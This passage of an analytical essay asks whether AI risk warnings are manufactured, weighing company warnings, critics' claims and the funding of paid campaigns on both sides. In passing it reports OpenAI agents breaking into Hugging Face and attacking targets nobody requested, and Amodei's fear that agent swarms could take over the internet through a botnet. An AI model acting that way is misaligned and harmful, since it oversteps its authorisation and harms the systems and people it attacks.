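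The theories also conflict over the effect of open disagreement among experts. Kasperson and colleagues expected it to increase alarm, because people conclude that nobody understands the hazard, but the tobacco companies paid for disagreement to reduce alarm. Both could be right if Kasperson and colleagues had in mind risks the public already feared, whereas smokers had a familiar habit that they enjoyed and found hard to give up. AI has both kinds of audience. People who rely on a chatbot every day may take a dispute between experts as permission to carry on, while those who have never used one may become afraid.

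The theories also differ over what happens as AI becomes familiar. Slovic's work suggests that fear should gradually decline, at least for the uses people know well. Douglas and Wildavsky would expect the camps to keep disagreeing, because each interprets new evidence through its own values. Kuran and Sunstein would expect long periods of agreement and then an abrupt change after a small shock. Surveys repeated over several years could show whether fear declines slowly, opinion stays divided, or opinion shifts suddenly.

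The theories also disagree about warnings from people who stand to gain from them. If AI companies benefit from fear of their products, a simple theory of self-interest predicts that they will spread it themselves. Kuran and Sunstein's account implies that this is risky, because listeners discount a speaker with an obvious stake and may even shift toward the opposite view. In their example, a chemical industry spokesman's reassurances about Love Canal make people suspect a cover-up. A company that understood this would leave the warnings to people without an obvious stake, as Yandle's bootleggers left the moral case to the Baptists.

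The theories conflict most sharply over whether to insulate officials from public pressure. Kuran and Sunstein worry that a frightened public will push officials into wasteful rules, so they propose giving civil servants more insulation. Stigler's theory implies that this would leave officials open to industry influence, with less public pressure to counter it.

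## What AI companies say about danger and what they gain from it

AI companies have said publicly since 2019 that their products might be dangerous, whereas tobacco companies denied for decades that theirs were. The first well-known announcement came from a laboratory that had nothing to sell. Since then, the companies have described greater dangers, and more money now depends on public opinion of AI.

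### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release the full version. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, and GPT-2 had learned to do so from eight million web pages. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), described how people might abuse such a system to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords. These are mostly everyday harms, and the announcement did not mention extinction.

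When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it wrote that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water. The company was not sure that withholding the model was right, and it knew that other researchers could build a copy. It also asked governments to monitor the spread of such systems, and ended the announcement by inviting readers to apply for jobs at OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the announcement, later helped to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals.

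OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. It released a version with 117 million parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) alongside the announcement, versions with 345 million and 762 million in May and August, and the full version with 1.5 billion in November. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI had concluded the process helped it anticipate misuse and was worth repeating. Some outsiders supported the caution. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could make sustainable progress only if laboratories considered misuse before releasing their models.

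### Two open letters

The two open letters of 2023 came from different organisations and asked for different things. In March the Future of Life Institute published "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed it, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. The letter raised the possibility of losing control of civilisation, and also mentioned propaganda and lost jobs.

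In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. The statement asked nothing specific of their laboratories, unlike the earlier letter asking them to stop work, which none of the three had signed.

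Critics are sometimes imprecise about the details. Kayser-Bril's (2026) article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, attributes the May statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it but did not publish it. He also writes that none of the executives behind the March letter kept to the pause. Musk did not, since he set up xAI that same month, but most signatories were not training giant models that they could have paused.

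### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not put on general sale, and described it as "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in existing software. Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model, its first for a model that customers could not buy, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic instead gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a consortium that would use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

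Anthropic gave access to its best model to twelve named partners, including Amazon Web Services, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. WaveSpeed, an AI vendor, put Anthropic's contribution at $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits average about $2 million per organisation, but they probably cost Anthropic less because they pay for its own product. They also introduced some very large potential customers to the model. But Anthropic gave up general sales of the model, at least until it had built better safeguards. Willison, an independent software developer, thought the security risks were credible and called the extra time for defenders "a reasonable trade-off".

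### The calls for a slowdown

In January, Amodei (2026) warned of serious danger from AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, but he objected to "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He counted AI companies among the dangers, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Quartz was critical, describing the warning as coming "from a podium built out of venture capital".

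Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

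He proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

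The other companies responded within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. on Saturday 12 September. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m., and Hassabis endorsed the essay's direction at 7 p.m. Berkowitz says that Musk had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the March 2023 letter.

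Many people called Amodei's proposal a pause, including the digital rights group Fight for the Future in its *Statement* (2026). Wheatley (2026) pointed out in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei had not asked for one. He wanted more time between major advances so that companies and evaluators could test each model properly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

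### Danger as advertisement

Critics draw on these episodes to argue that AI companies profit from frightening people. Some argue that warnings about danger make the technology seem more powerful, which helps to sell it. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, reasons that companies with such enormous valuations need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than one that could cause extinction. He jokes that AI able to destroy civilisation could also handle some work emails.

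Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and empowerment, which suggests that companies use a different pitch for the public. Recent advertisements show AI organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. If danger sold AI to ordinary customers, companies would presumably put it in their advertisements. Danger may still impress investors, but Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, acknowledges that AI stocks fell during the September warnings. A few days of falling prices prove little, especially while a war with Iran was unsettling markets, but nobody has shown that the warnings raised any company's share price.

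A reputation for taking danger seriously helps Anthropic to hire, according to its chief executive, Amodei. In his November essay he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and he calls the process a "Race to the Top". Amodei presents the hiring advantage as the reason the strategy works, whereas a critic would call it a conflict of interest.

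### Changing the subject

Kayser-Bril argues that alarm about the future draws regulators' attention away from present problems. In early 2023, he writes, politicians were discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. He says talk of extinction made those problems look small and let companies claim that only they could control what they had made. He notes that an American government document from 2016 and a European Commission one from 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks, but by September 2023 the Commission's president was repeating the words of the May statement.

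Kayser-Bril thinks Musk tried the same trick in 2013 by promoting the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to stop a planned high-speed railway in California. Kayser-Bril says this worked, but California began building the railway in 2015.

Lennard makes a similar argument about September 2026. Americans of different political loyalties were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms, and company heads began talking about the end of the world. Whatever the company heads believe, she writes, such talk is "a highly convenient way to not address" harms that are already known.

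Both arguments rely heavily on timing, but other events happened at the same time. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the Commission's 2021 document and its president's speech, and either could have changed officials' minds without a campaign. The Hugging Face breach came shortly before the 2026 warnings. OpenAI's first famous warning also directed attention to fake news, abuse and phishing, the kinds of harm that alarm supposedly distracts from.

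The proposals of late 2026 give the critics more support. Amodei's outline for legislation covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace of development. Little of this would obviously help people who were rejected for a job by biased software or who live next to a data centre. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) cites an alternative from Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm their products cause.

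### Rules that suit the leader

Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would require every company to do testing that Anthropic already does and would slow a race that Anthropic is winning. Amodei nearly concedes the second point when he writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on who has to slow down. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead, meaning that its rival needs six months to reach the leader's present level. If both halve their speed, the rival will need twelve months, so the leader's advantage, measured in time, has doubled. But if only the leader halves its speed, the rival draws level after twelve months, because by then both have reached

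6 + (12 ÷ 2) = 12 months of full-speed progress.

Amodei worries about the second case with China, and argues that American companies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead. A small company exempt from the limits would have the same advantage as China, so a rule that applies only to the largest developers could hurt them.

Karpf also criticizes the idea of embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the law requires their presence and the government can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises some entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year, and he argues that an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic.

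Amodei suggests METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as a possible evaluator. Karpf quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". A law could solve that problem, and Amodei asks governments to impose the requirement on other leading companies. Fight for the Future accepts that the danger is real and wants strict regulation, but asks legislators to listen to independent experts and affected communities, and to avoid "entrenching the largest players".

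### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Alarm may also give companies authority. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that governments have never agreed on how much AI risk the public should bear, and that AI companies and safety organisations have stepped in to decide instead. Both authors work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry.

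They contrast this with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, thought that technologists in a democracy should measure a risk and leave society to decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about one death per 10,000 people per year, the level of risk that people normally accept in everyday life. In a population of one million, that is

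1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100 deaths a year.

People can argue that 100 is too many, and engineers can estimate whether a power station would exceed it. Engineers also grade protective systems by how often they fail when needed, which is 1 to 10 per cent of the time in the lowest grade and less than 0.01 per cent in the highest. AI companies promise in their safety frameworks that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", but they don't define the term or attach a number to it, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it has kept the promise.

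Starr also distinguished two ways of valuing harm, which later engineers formalised as societal risk and individual risk. Societal risk is the chance of a single event that kills many people, while individual risk is one person's chance of dying in a given year. He thought democracies used both, whereas autocracies and armies gave too much weight to societal risk. Khlaaf and Myers West see the same imbalance in AI policy. In their view, talk of existential risk and of an arms race with China can make people less safe, because it has helped to push AI models into military use that would fail ordinary safety standards.

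A numerical limit would be harder to apply to AI than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. Nuclear engineers could estimate how often a pump or a valve fails, but no such record exists for AI systems escaping human control, so any number would be largely a guess. They also treat many claims about dangerous capabilities as speculative, which has been harder to defend for hacking since 2025. Their argument about authority doesn't depend on this, because even a perfect measurement of a danger would not determine how much of it people should accept.

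A sense of urgency can also shift decisions towards companies. In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) closely read 31 prominent texts about AI, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release. Enthusiasts wrote 13 of them, "catastrophists" 10 and critics 5, and the other 3 presented several views. The researchers found recurring assumptions about time that left less room for democratic decisions, and economic assumptions that supported particular political interests. They chose the texts by hand, so the study can't show how common these assumptions are.

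Amodei expresses such urgency in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The hobbits in the story are trying to wake Treebeard up, and Amodei has repeatedly asked for legislation, although a reader might take the comparison to mean that companies will have to decide for themselves.

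### Belief and motive

Amodei's record makes it hard to argue that he invented the danger to sell a product. He was working on AI risk by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the paper he cites from that year, discussed accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase to clean faster. Altman wrote in 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. OpenAI did not sell access to a language model until 2020, the year after it withheld GPT-2.

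A sincere belief can still be profitable. If investors and recruits favour founders who talk about world-changing power, founders who believe in it will raise more money than those who don't. Believers could then come to run the industry without anyone having lied. Karpf thinks Amodei means what he says, though he does not extend this trust to Altman or Musk. He argues that Amodei still puts his commercial ambitions first, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026.

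Public statements often fit more than one motive. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But Anthropic was behind OpenAI in 2023 and, by Karpf's account, ahead of it in 2026. Amodei's opinion and his company's interest changed in the same direction, and the essay cannot show which mattered more.

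A company's statements are better evidence of what it promised, and when, than of its motives. Outsiders can use them to compare its promises with its conduct. Evidence of motive would have to come from executives' internal records, like those that lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release. Kayser-Bril begins his article with the tobacco executives' meeting in 1953 but has no such record for AI. He thinks AI executives are more likely to have noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than to have secretly agreed on a plan.

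### What the warnings cost

By late 2026, AI companies were also facing lawsuits partly because of their warnings. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one.

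On 12 November, non-profits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They asked a court to block further development of the most advanced models, and quoted company leaders' warnings as evidence. The other lawsuit attacks the companies for the opposite reason, that they agreed to slow down. Executives may not have foreseen either lawsuit, so the lawsuits are weak evidence of why they warned of danger. But if the cases go far enough, the companies could be forced to hand over internal records that would contain better evidence.

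OpenAI may have accepted another cost for the sake of safety when it decided not to sell shares to the public in 2026, or safety may have been a respectable explanation for a decision that was already likely. Altman said that, given everything happening with safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". But Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, notes that OpenAI had reportedly been leaning towards a delay since June. SpaceX's shares had tumbled soon after their debut, and markets were nervous.

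David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, proposed a tougher test, daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, their warnings were "just another bid for regulatory capture". By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and said it had taken first steps towards following its own proposed rules. But letting evaluators in costs much less than postponing a profitable model, so this is only modest evidence against Sacks's suspicion.

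AI companies also play danger down. Kayser-Bril reports that in a trial in early 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, ridiculed fears of an AI takeover. Time magazine reported the same year that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. In 2024, OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required precautions against catastrophic harm from the largest models.

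The addiction trial is consistent with the critics' theory, because a company trying to distract from present harms would deny them while publicising future ones. The California bill is harder for the critics to explain, because a company trying to steer regulators towards catastrophic risk should have welcomed it, unless it wanted people to fear that risk but did not want to be regulated.

### Checking the warnings

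Outsiders have since checked some of these warnings, at least in part. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that research by OpenAI's partners confirmed that GPT-2's text could be as credible as New York Times articles. But OpenAI's follow-up report in 2019 found no malicious use of the versions it had released.

The staged release may have prevented the misuse. But OpenAI knew of five other groups that had built the full model by then, so anyone determined to misuse such a system might not have needed OpenAI's copy. OpenAI was right about the kinds of harm language models would cause, but expected them several years too early. Fake articles, impersonation and automated fraud became common later, with far more capable models.

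Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview has held up better. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to defeat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. By December, two OpenAI models had defeated its hardest one without human help, as the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). The institute, which has no AI product to sell, had thus found the kind of ability that Anthropic described, and more of it in a competitor's models.

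The contrast with GPT-2 is smaller than it first appears, because the two checks measured different things. Outsiders confirmed that both models had worrying abilities. For GPT-2, OpenAI also looked for actual misuse and found none, whereas the institute ran its tests on simulated networks with no active defenders and with the December models' safeguards switched off. Those tests show what the models can do, but not how much damage criminals will do with them.

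These tests also provide little evidence about extinction, which nobody can simulate on a practice network. Amodei's warning about a botnet does have a time frame, since the 6 to 12 months he gave will end between March and September 2027. But he predicted only what a swarm of agents could do by then, so the absence of such a botnet would not prove him wrong.

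## Who pays for messages about AI risk

AI companies get news coverage whenever they publish a warning, but other groups usually have to pay for attention. Since 2025, campaign groups, investors, philanthropists and AI companies have paid for television advertisements, social media posts, journalism and election campaigns, some to make the public more worried about AI and others to make it less worried. Payment records are good evidence of who supplied a message, but weak evidence of whether the payer believed it, how many people saw it, or whether it changed anyone's mind.

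### Advertising for stricter rules

On 9 February 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, announced "Protect What's Human", an advertising campaign to win support for stricter regulation of the most advanced AI. Huxiu's Chinese feature *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is manufacturing AI anxiety for us", 2026) reports an initial budget of up to $8 million. The institute concentrated first on Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, and put $1.2 million into local television, streaming services and social media in North Carolina.

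The two main advertisements, "Wisdom" and "Hands", show almost no technology. They show children on bicycles, a young man with a guitar, farmers, carpenters and young parents, and they end with a line about how human hands built America. The institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, uses more frightening language elsewhere. He has compared AI to a runaway freight train, and in Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026) he warned that unchecked development could lead to machines running civilisation.

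The campaign also pays members of the public to post. A public relations firm, People First, runs a recruitment page for construction workers, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans, and doesn't require them to have many followers. Recruits write from a common outline, revise their drafts, publish, and receive their fee 10 to 15 working days later. They may agree with every word they post, but viewers who don't know about the outline will overestimate how many people reached that opinion independently.

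Other organisations that warn of extinction are building similar networks. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence statement of 2023, advertised for a social media manager at $120,000 to $160,000 a year. The manager would "build the amplifier network" by recruiting creators and video editors to repost the centre's material. This Week in Startups' *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex* summarises a Washington Post report that the British group ControlAI, the Seismic Foundation and the Future of Life Institute were working with influencers on messages about superintelligent AI subjugating or destroying humanity. The Future of Life Institute has also supported television messages about families.

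Sabine Hossenfelder, a German theoretical physicist who makes popular science videos, said on 5 September 2026 that a lobbying firm had offered her a large fee to promote the claim that AI would wipe out humanity. She refused the offer. According to Huxiu, the firm would not name its client and had already written the script, including the papers she should cite and the fear she should show on camera. She also said that others pay for optimism about AI in the same way, and that most such deals stay secret.

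Her account is evidence that somebody tried to buy an extinction warning, but it rests on her word. No client was named and no payment was made, so nobody can trace the money or tell how common such offers are. Some audiences are also receptive to accusations that warnings are paid for. Within a day, *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us* (Worrall, 2026) had repeated the story to readers of Watts Up With That?, a blog that has long disputed warnings about climate change.

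### Bereaved parents and broader rules

Megan Garcia of Florida features prominently in "Protect What's Human". Her 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with an AI chatbot. She sued the companies involved and has testified repeatedly in Congress. The Future of Life Institute's announcement quoted her warning that AI has entered families' homes and children's lives without most parents knowing.

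Huxiu objects that a private tragedy gains political weight when an $8 million campaign places it alongside advertising budgets and demands for regulation, and that hardly anyone will question a grieving mother the way experts question a technical forecast. Neither objection makes the mother's account less true, and she was campaigning in her own right. The death of a teenager who confided in a chatbot is direct evidence for rules about chatbots and children, but it is much weaker evidence for controls on training the largest models, which some of the same campaigners also want.

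The alliance extends beyond one family. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March statement about keeping humans in charge of AI. Other signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Parents RISE!, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had counted Grok's sexualised images two months earlier. The alliance gives groups worried about extinction sympathetic partners with many members, and it gives unions and parents' groups wealthy allies.

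A group known for warning about the end of humanity has spent its advertising budget on messages about children, work and family. This counts against the distraction claim, at least as it applies to the messages campaigners put out. Critics could reply that campaigners use these everyday harms only to win support for rules about something else. To test that, they would have to look at which protections the groups keep fighting for when legislators start cutting a bill.

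### Paid posts for the industry

Build American AI is an advocacy group that does not disclose its donors. It has ties to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. According to a WIRED magazine report cited by Huxiu, the group's campaign offered TikTok creators $5,000 per video. The script included the claim that AI safety regulation would cause America to lose the technology race.

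Nathan Leamer, the group's executive director, made the same argument to the New York Post, saying that the main consequence of "AI doomerism" would be that America falls behind (quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*). The campaign thus reassures people about AI partly by alarming them about other countries. When WIRED asked about Leading the Future, the political network behind Build American AI, OpenAI replied that it had no organisational relationship with the network and had given it no company money. That reply is compatible with large personal donations from OpenAI's president.

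A larger operation came to light on 16 November 2026, when Model Republic published *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* The article concluded that more than 80 influencers on X had "likely" received money to promote articles about AI, in at least two dozen campaigns over more than a year. Most of the promoted articles favoured the industry, and only three took a cautious or pro-safety view. Model Republic's publisher, the Midas Project, has a stake in the story because it campaigns on AI companies, but it also published the data for others to check.

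The evidence of payment comes mainly from the links in the posts. They sent readers through a third party's site, which recorded a code for the influencer and the campaign, before the article loaded. Many of the final addresses contained the tag "urban_legend", which matches the name of Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers. Its archived terms from 2023 offer creators fees for "conversions", such as clicks or sign-ups. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of these links also invited followers to become paid influencers through the firm.

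Some of the articles appear to have been advertisements too. The website Trending Politics had filed four of its five promoted articles as sponsored. Upward News, which sells editorial advertisements, ran an unsigned article praising the sale of Nvidia chips to China. Urban Legend created its first link to that article within two and a half hours of publication. Urban Legend declined to comment, and the websites did not respond.

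This is strong circumstantial evidence that the influencers were working for Urban Legend. It is much less clear who hired the firm. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, which is good evidence that the group was the client for that campaign. The evidence linking the firm to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to the Trump adviser David Sacks, is weaker and consists partly of campaigns that promoted articles by the group's senior policy adviser, Jordan Schachtel. Several campaigns served Nvidia's interests, but that shows only that Nvidia had a motive.

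The content of the posts also suggests that they came from several clients rather than a single coordinated plan. Many attacked OpenAI as "woke", which would be an odd message for a group close to OpenAI's president to pay for. Urban Legend takes work from clients who disagree with one another, and most of the at least 8,000 posts that Model Republic traced through the tracking site were not about AI.

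### Counting the philanthropic money

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture and critic of "AI doom" groups, has spent years mapping the hundreds of organisations that want to strictly regulate or halt advanced AI. According to Fortune (2025), she estimates that a small circle of donors has put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI, and that Open Philanthropy gave by far the most. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, works with the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Sacks has cited Weiss-Blatt's research to argue that public distrust of AI is manufactured.

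Totals of this kind can easily count the same money twice or include money that nobody has given yet. For example, if a foundation gives $10 million to an intermediary, which passes $6 million of it to a campaign group and expects another $5 million next year, adding all three entries gives $21 million, although only $10 million has left the foundation. Weiss-Blatt's work is useful for showing who funds whom and how heavily the field depends on one donor. But her total includes research, so it does not measure spending on public messages and cannot fairly be compared with an advertising budget.

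Other maps of this funding show even larger sums. The Bull Moose Project, in a report publicised by the New York Post, said a network of donors centred on Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. It said $611 million, about a tenth of the amount spent, had been donated to candidates, AI safety organisations and groups that do not disclose their donors. Pixel Envy, a technology blog, called the Post's presentation "deceptive even for them".

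Much of what Coefficient Giving funds is unrelated to AI. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving and the Moskovitz–Tuna foundation would give $4.5 billion over three years to causes recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective ways to improve global health. At least $2 billion of that is for malaria, so counting the organisation's whole budget as "doomer" money would include spending on malaria prevention.

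Even AI safety funding often pays for work other than messages, such as investigations. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, the non-profit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant. An investigation can cause alarm, but outsiders can check its findings in a way they can't check an advertisement about farmers and guitars.

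Philanthropists also pay for journalism. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* attacks the Tarbell fellowship, which pays reporters for up to two years to cover AI in newsrooms such as NBC News, Bloomberg and the Guardian. Schachtel, who runs The Dossier, was accusing other writers of taking money from funders with an interest in the coverage, though Urban Legend's influencers had promoted his own articles. Both arrangements deserve scrutiny, but a fellow's salary is weaker evidence of influence than a script. Critics would need to show that fellows cover AI differently from colleagues on the same beat, or that a funder influenced a story.

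Open Philanthropy disputed Weiss-Blatt's charges when Fortune asked about them. It says it funds safety work because the danger is real. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, an appeal for people to start new AI safety projects, says that "The world is not ready for transformative AI" and describes critical problems that nobody is responsible for solving. The grants are consistent with that belief, but they would also be consistent with a wish for influence, so their dollar total cannot establish whether the donors are sincere.

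### What the funders own

The donors' investments are more revealing, though they can be interpreted in two ways. Stan reports that the next wave of safety philanthropy, worth about $40 billion a year, depended on two stock-market listings by AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds AI safety, are "pretty leveraged into AI", meaning their wealth depends heavily on the industry's success. Chen also asks what would happen to safety funding if the leading AI companies lost 80 per cent of their value.

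A donor who owns AI shares and pays for calls to slow AI down appears to be spending money to make those shares less valuable. This makes the warning a little more credible, for the same reason that leaving Google made Hinton's warnings more credible. The argument fails if the donor expects the slowdown to protect today's leading companies from competitors, which might raise the value of the shares.

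Huxiu argues that public anxiety brings grant recipients such as the Center for AI Safety invitations to hearings, advisory positions and larger budgets. Like staff at cancer charities, many of their employees would need other jobs if the problem they work on turned out to be small.

### Election money on both sides

The best records cover the American elections of November 2026, because federal law requires many political committees to report what they raise and spend. Two rival networks of super PACs dominated the AI-related political money. A super PAC is a committee that may raise unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates, as long as it operates independently of them.

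Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that Brockman, his wife Anna, the firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave it $125 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and its non-profit arm, Public First Action, received $40 million from Anthropic. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* totals what each network spent for and against candidates, using filings up to 11 November 2026.

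| | Lighter regulation | Stronger regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Leading the Future | Public First |
| Largest known donors | The Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders: $125 million | Anthropic: $40 million |
| Spending aimed at Democratic voters | Think Big: $19.7 million | Jobs and Democracy: $18.9 million |
| Spending aimed at Republican voters | American Mission: $16.3 million | Defending Our Values: $7.9 million |
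| Total spent for and against candidates | $36.0 million | $26.8 million |

Together the two sides spent $62.8 million, by PaidForPolitics' count. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a higher figure of $79 million across 68 seats in Congress, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. PaidForPolitics leaves out newer committees such as Building the Future, which supports data centres, and Guardrails Alliance, which opposes candidates backed by Leading the Future. These omissions probably explain much of the gap. Federal totals also leave out state contests. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported in August that both sides were spending on those too.

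Some headline figures measure donations instead of spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers and a few wealthy individuals had given more than $180 million to political groups. This total includes money from Anthropic and from OpenAI's president, so it combines donations from supporters and opponents of regulation. White, in *Tech Influence Watch*, warns that donations, committee funds and election spending are the same money at different stages. Adding the $180 million to the $79 million would count many dollars twice.

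Outsiders also can't see into parts of both networks. Public First Action, which passed $24.3 million to its three super PACs, is a "social welfare" organisation and doesn't have to name its donors, although Anthropic announced its own gifts. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections. Such a condition has limited effect, because a gift that covers a group's other costs frees other donors' money for campaigning.

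Sledge's investigation for The Intercept found that the AI super PAC Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's request for comment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

### Advertisements that never mention AI

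Most of this election money did not buy messages about AI risk. Koltai, who works for the investigative group Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded one praising a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees likewise supported or criticised Trump depending on the audience.

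Donors can influence AI policy by helping to elect a friendly legislator, without changing voters' views of AI. These campaigns are therefore evidence that donors are trying to buy influence over laws, but only occasionally evidence of risk manufacturing. The $5,000 TikTok script is a much clearer example of risk manufacturing, though it cost much less.

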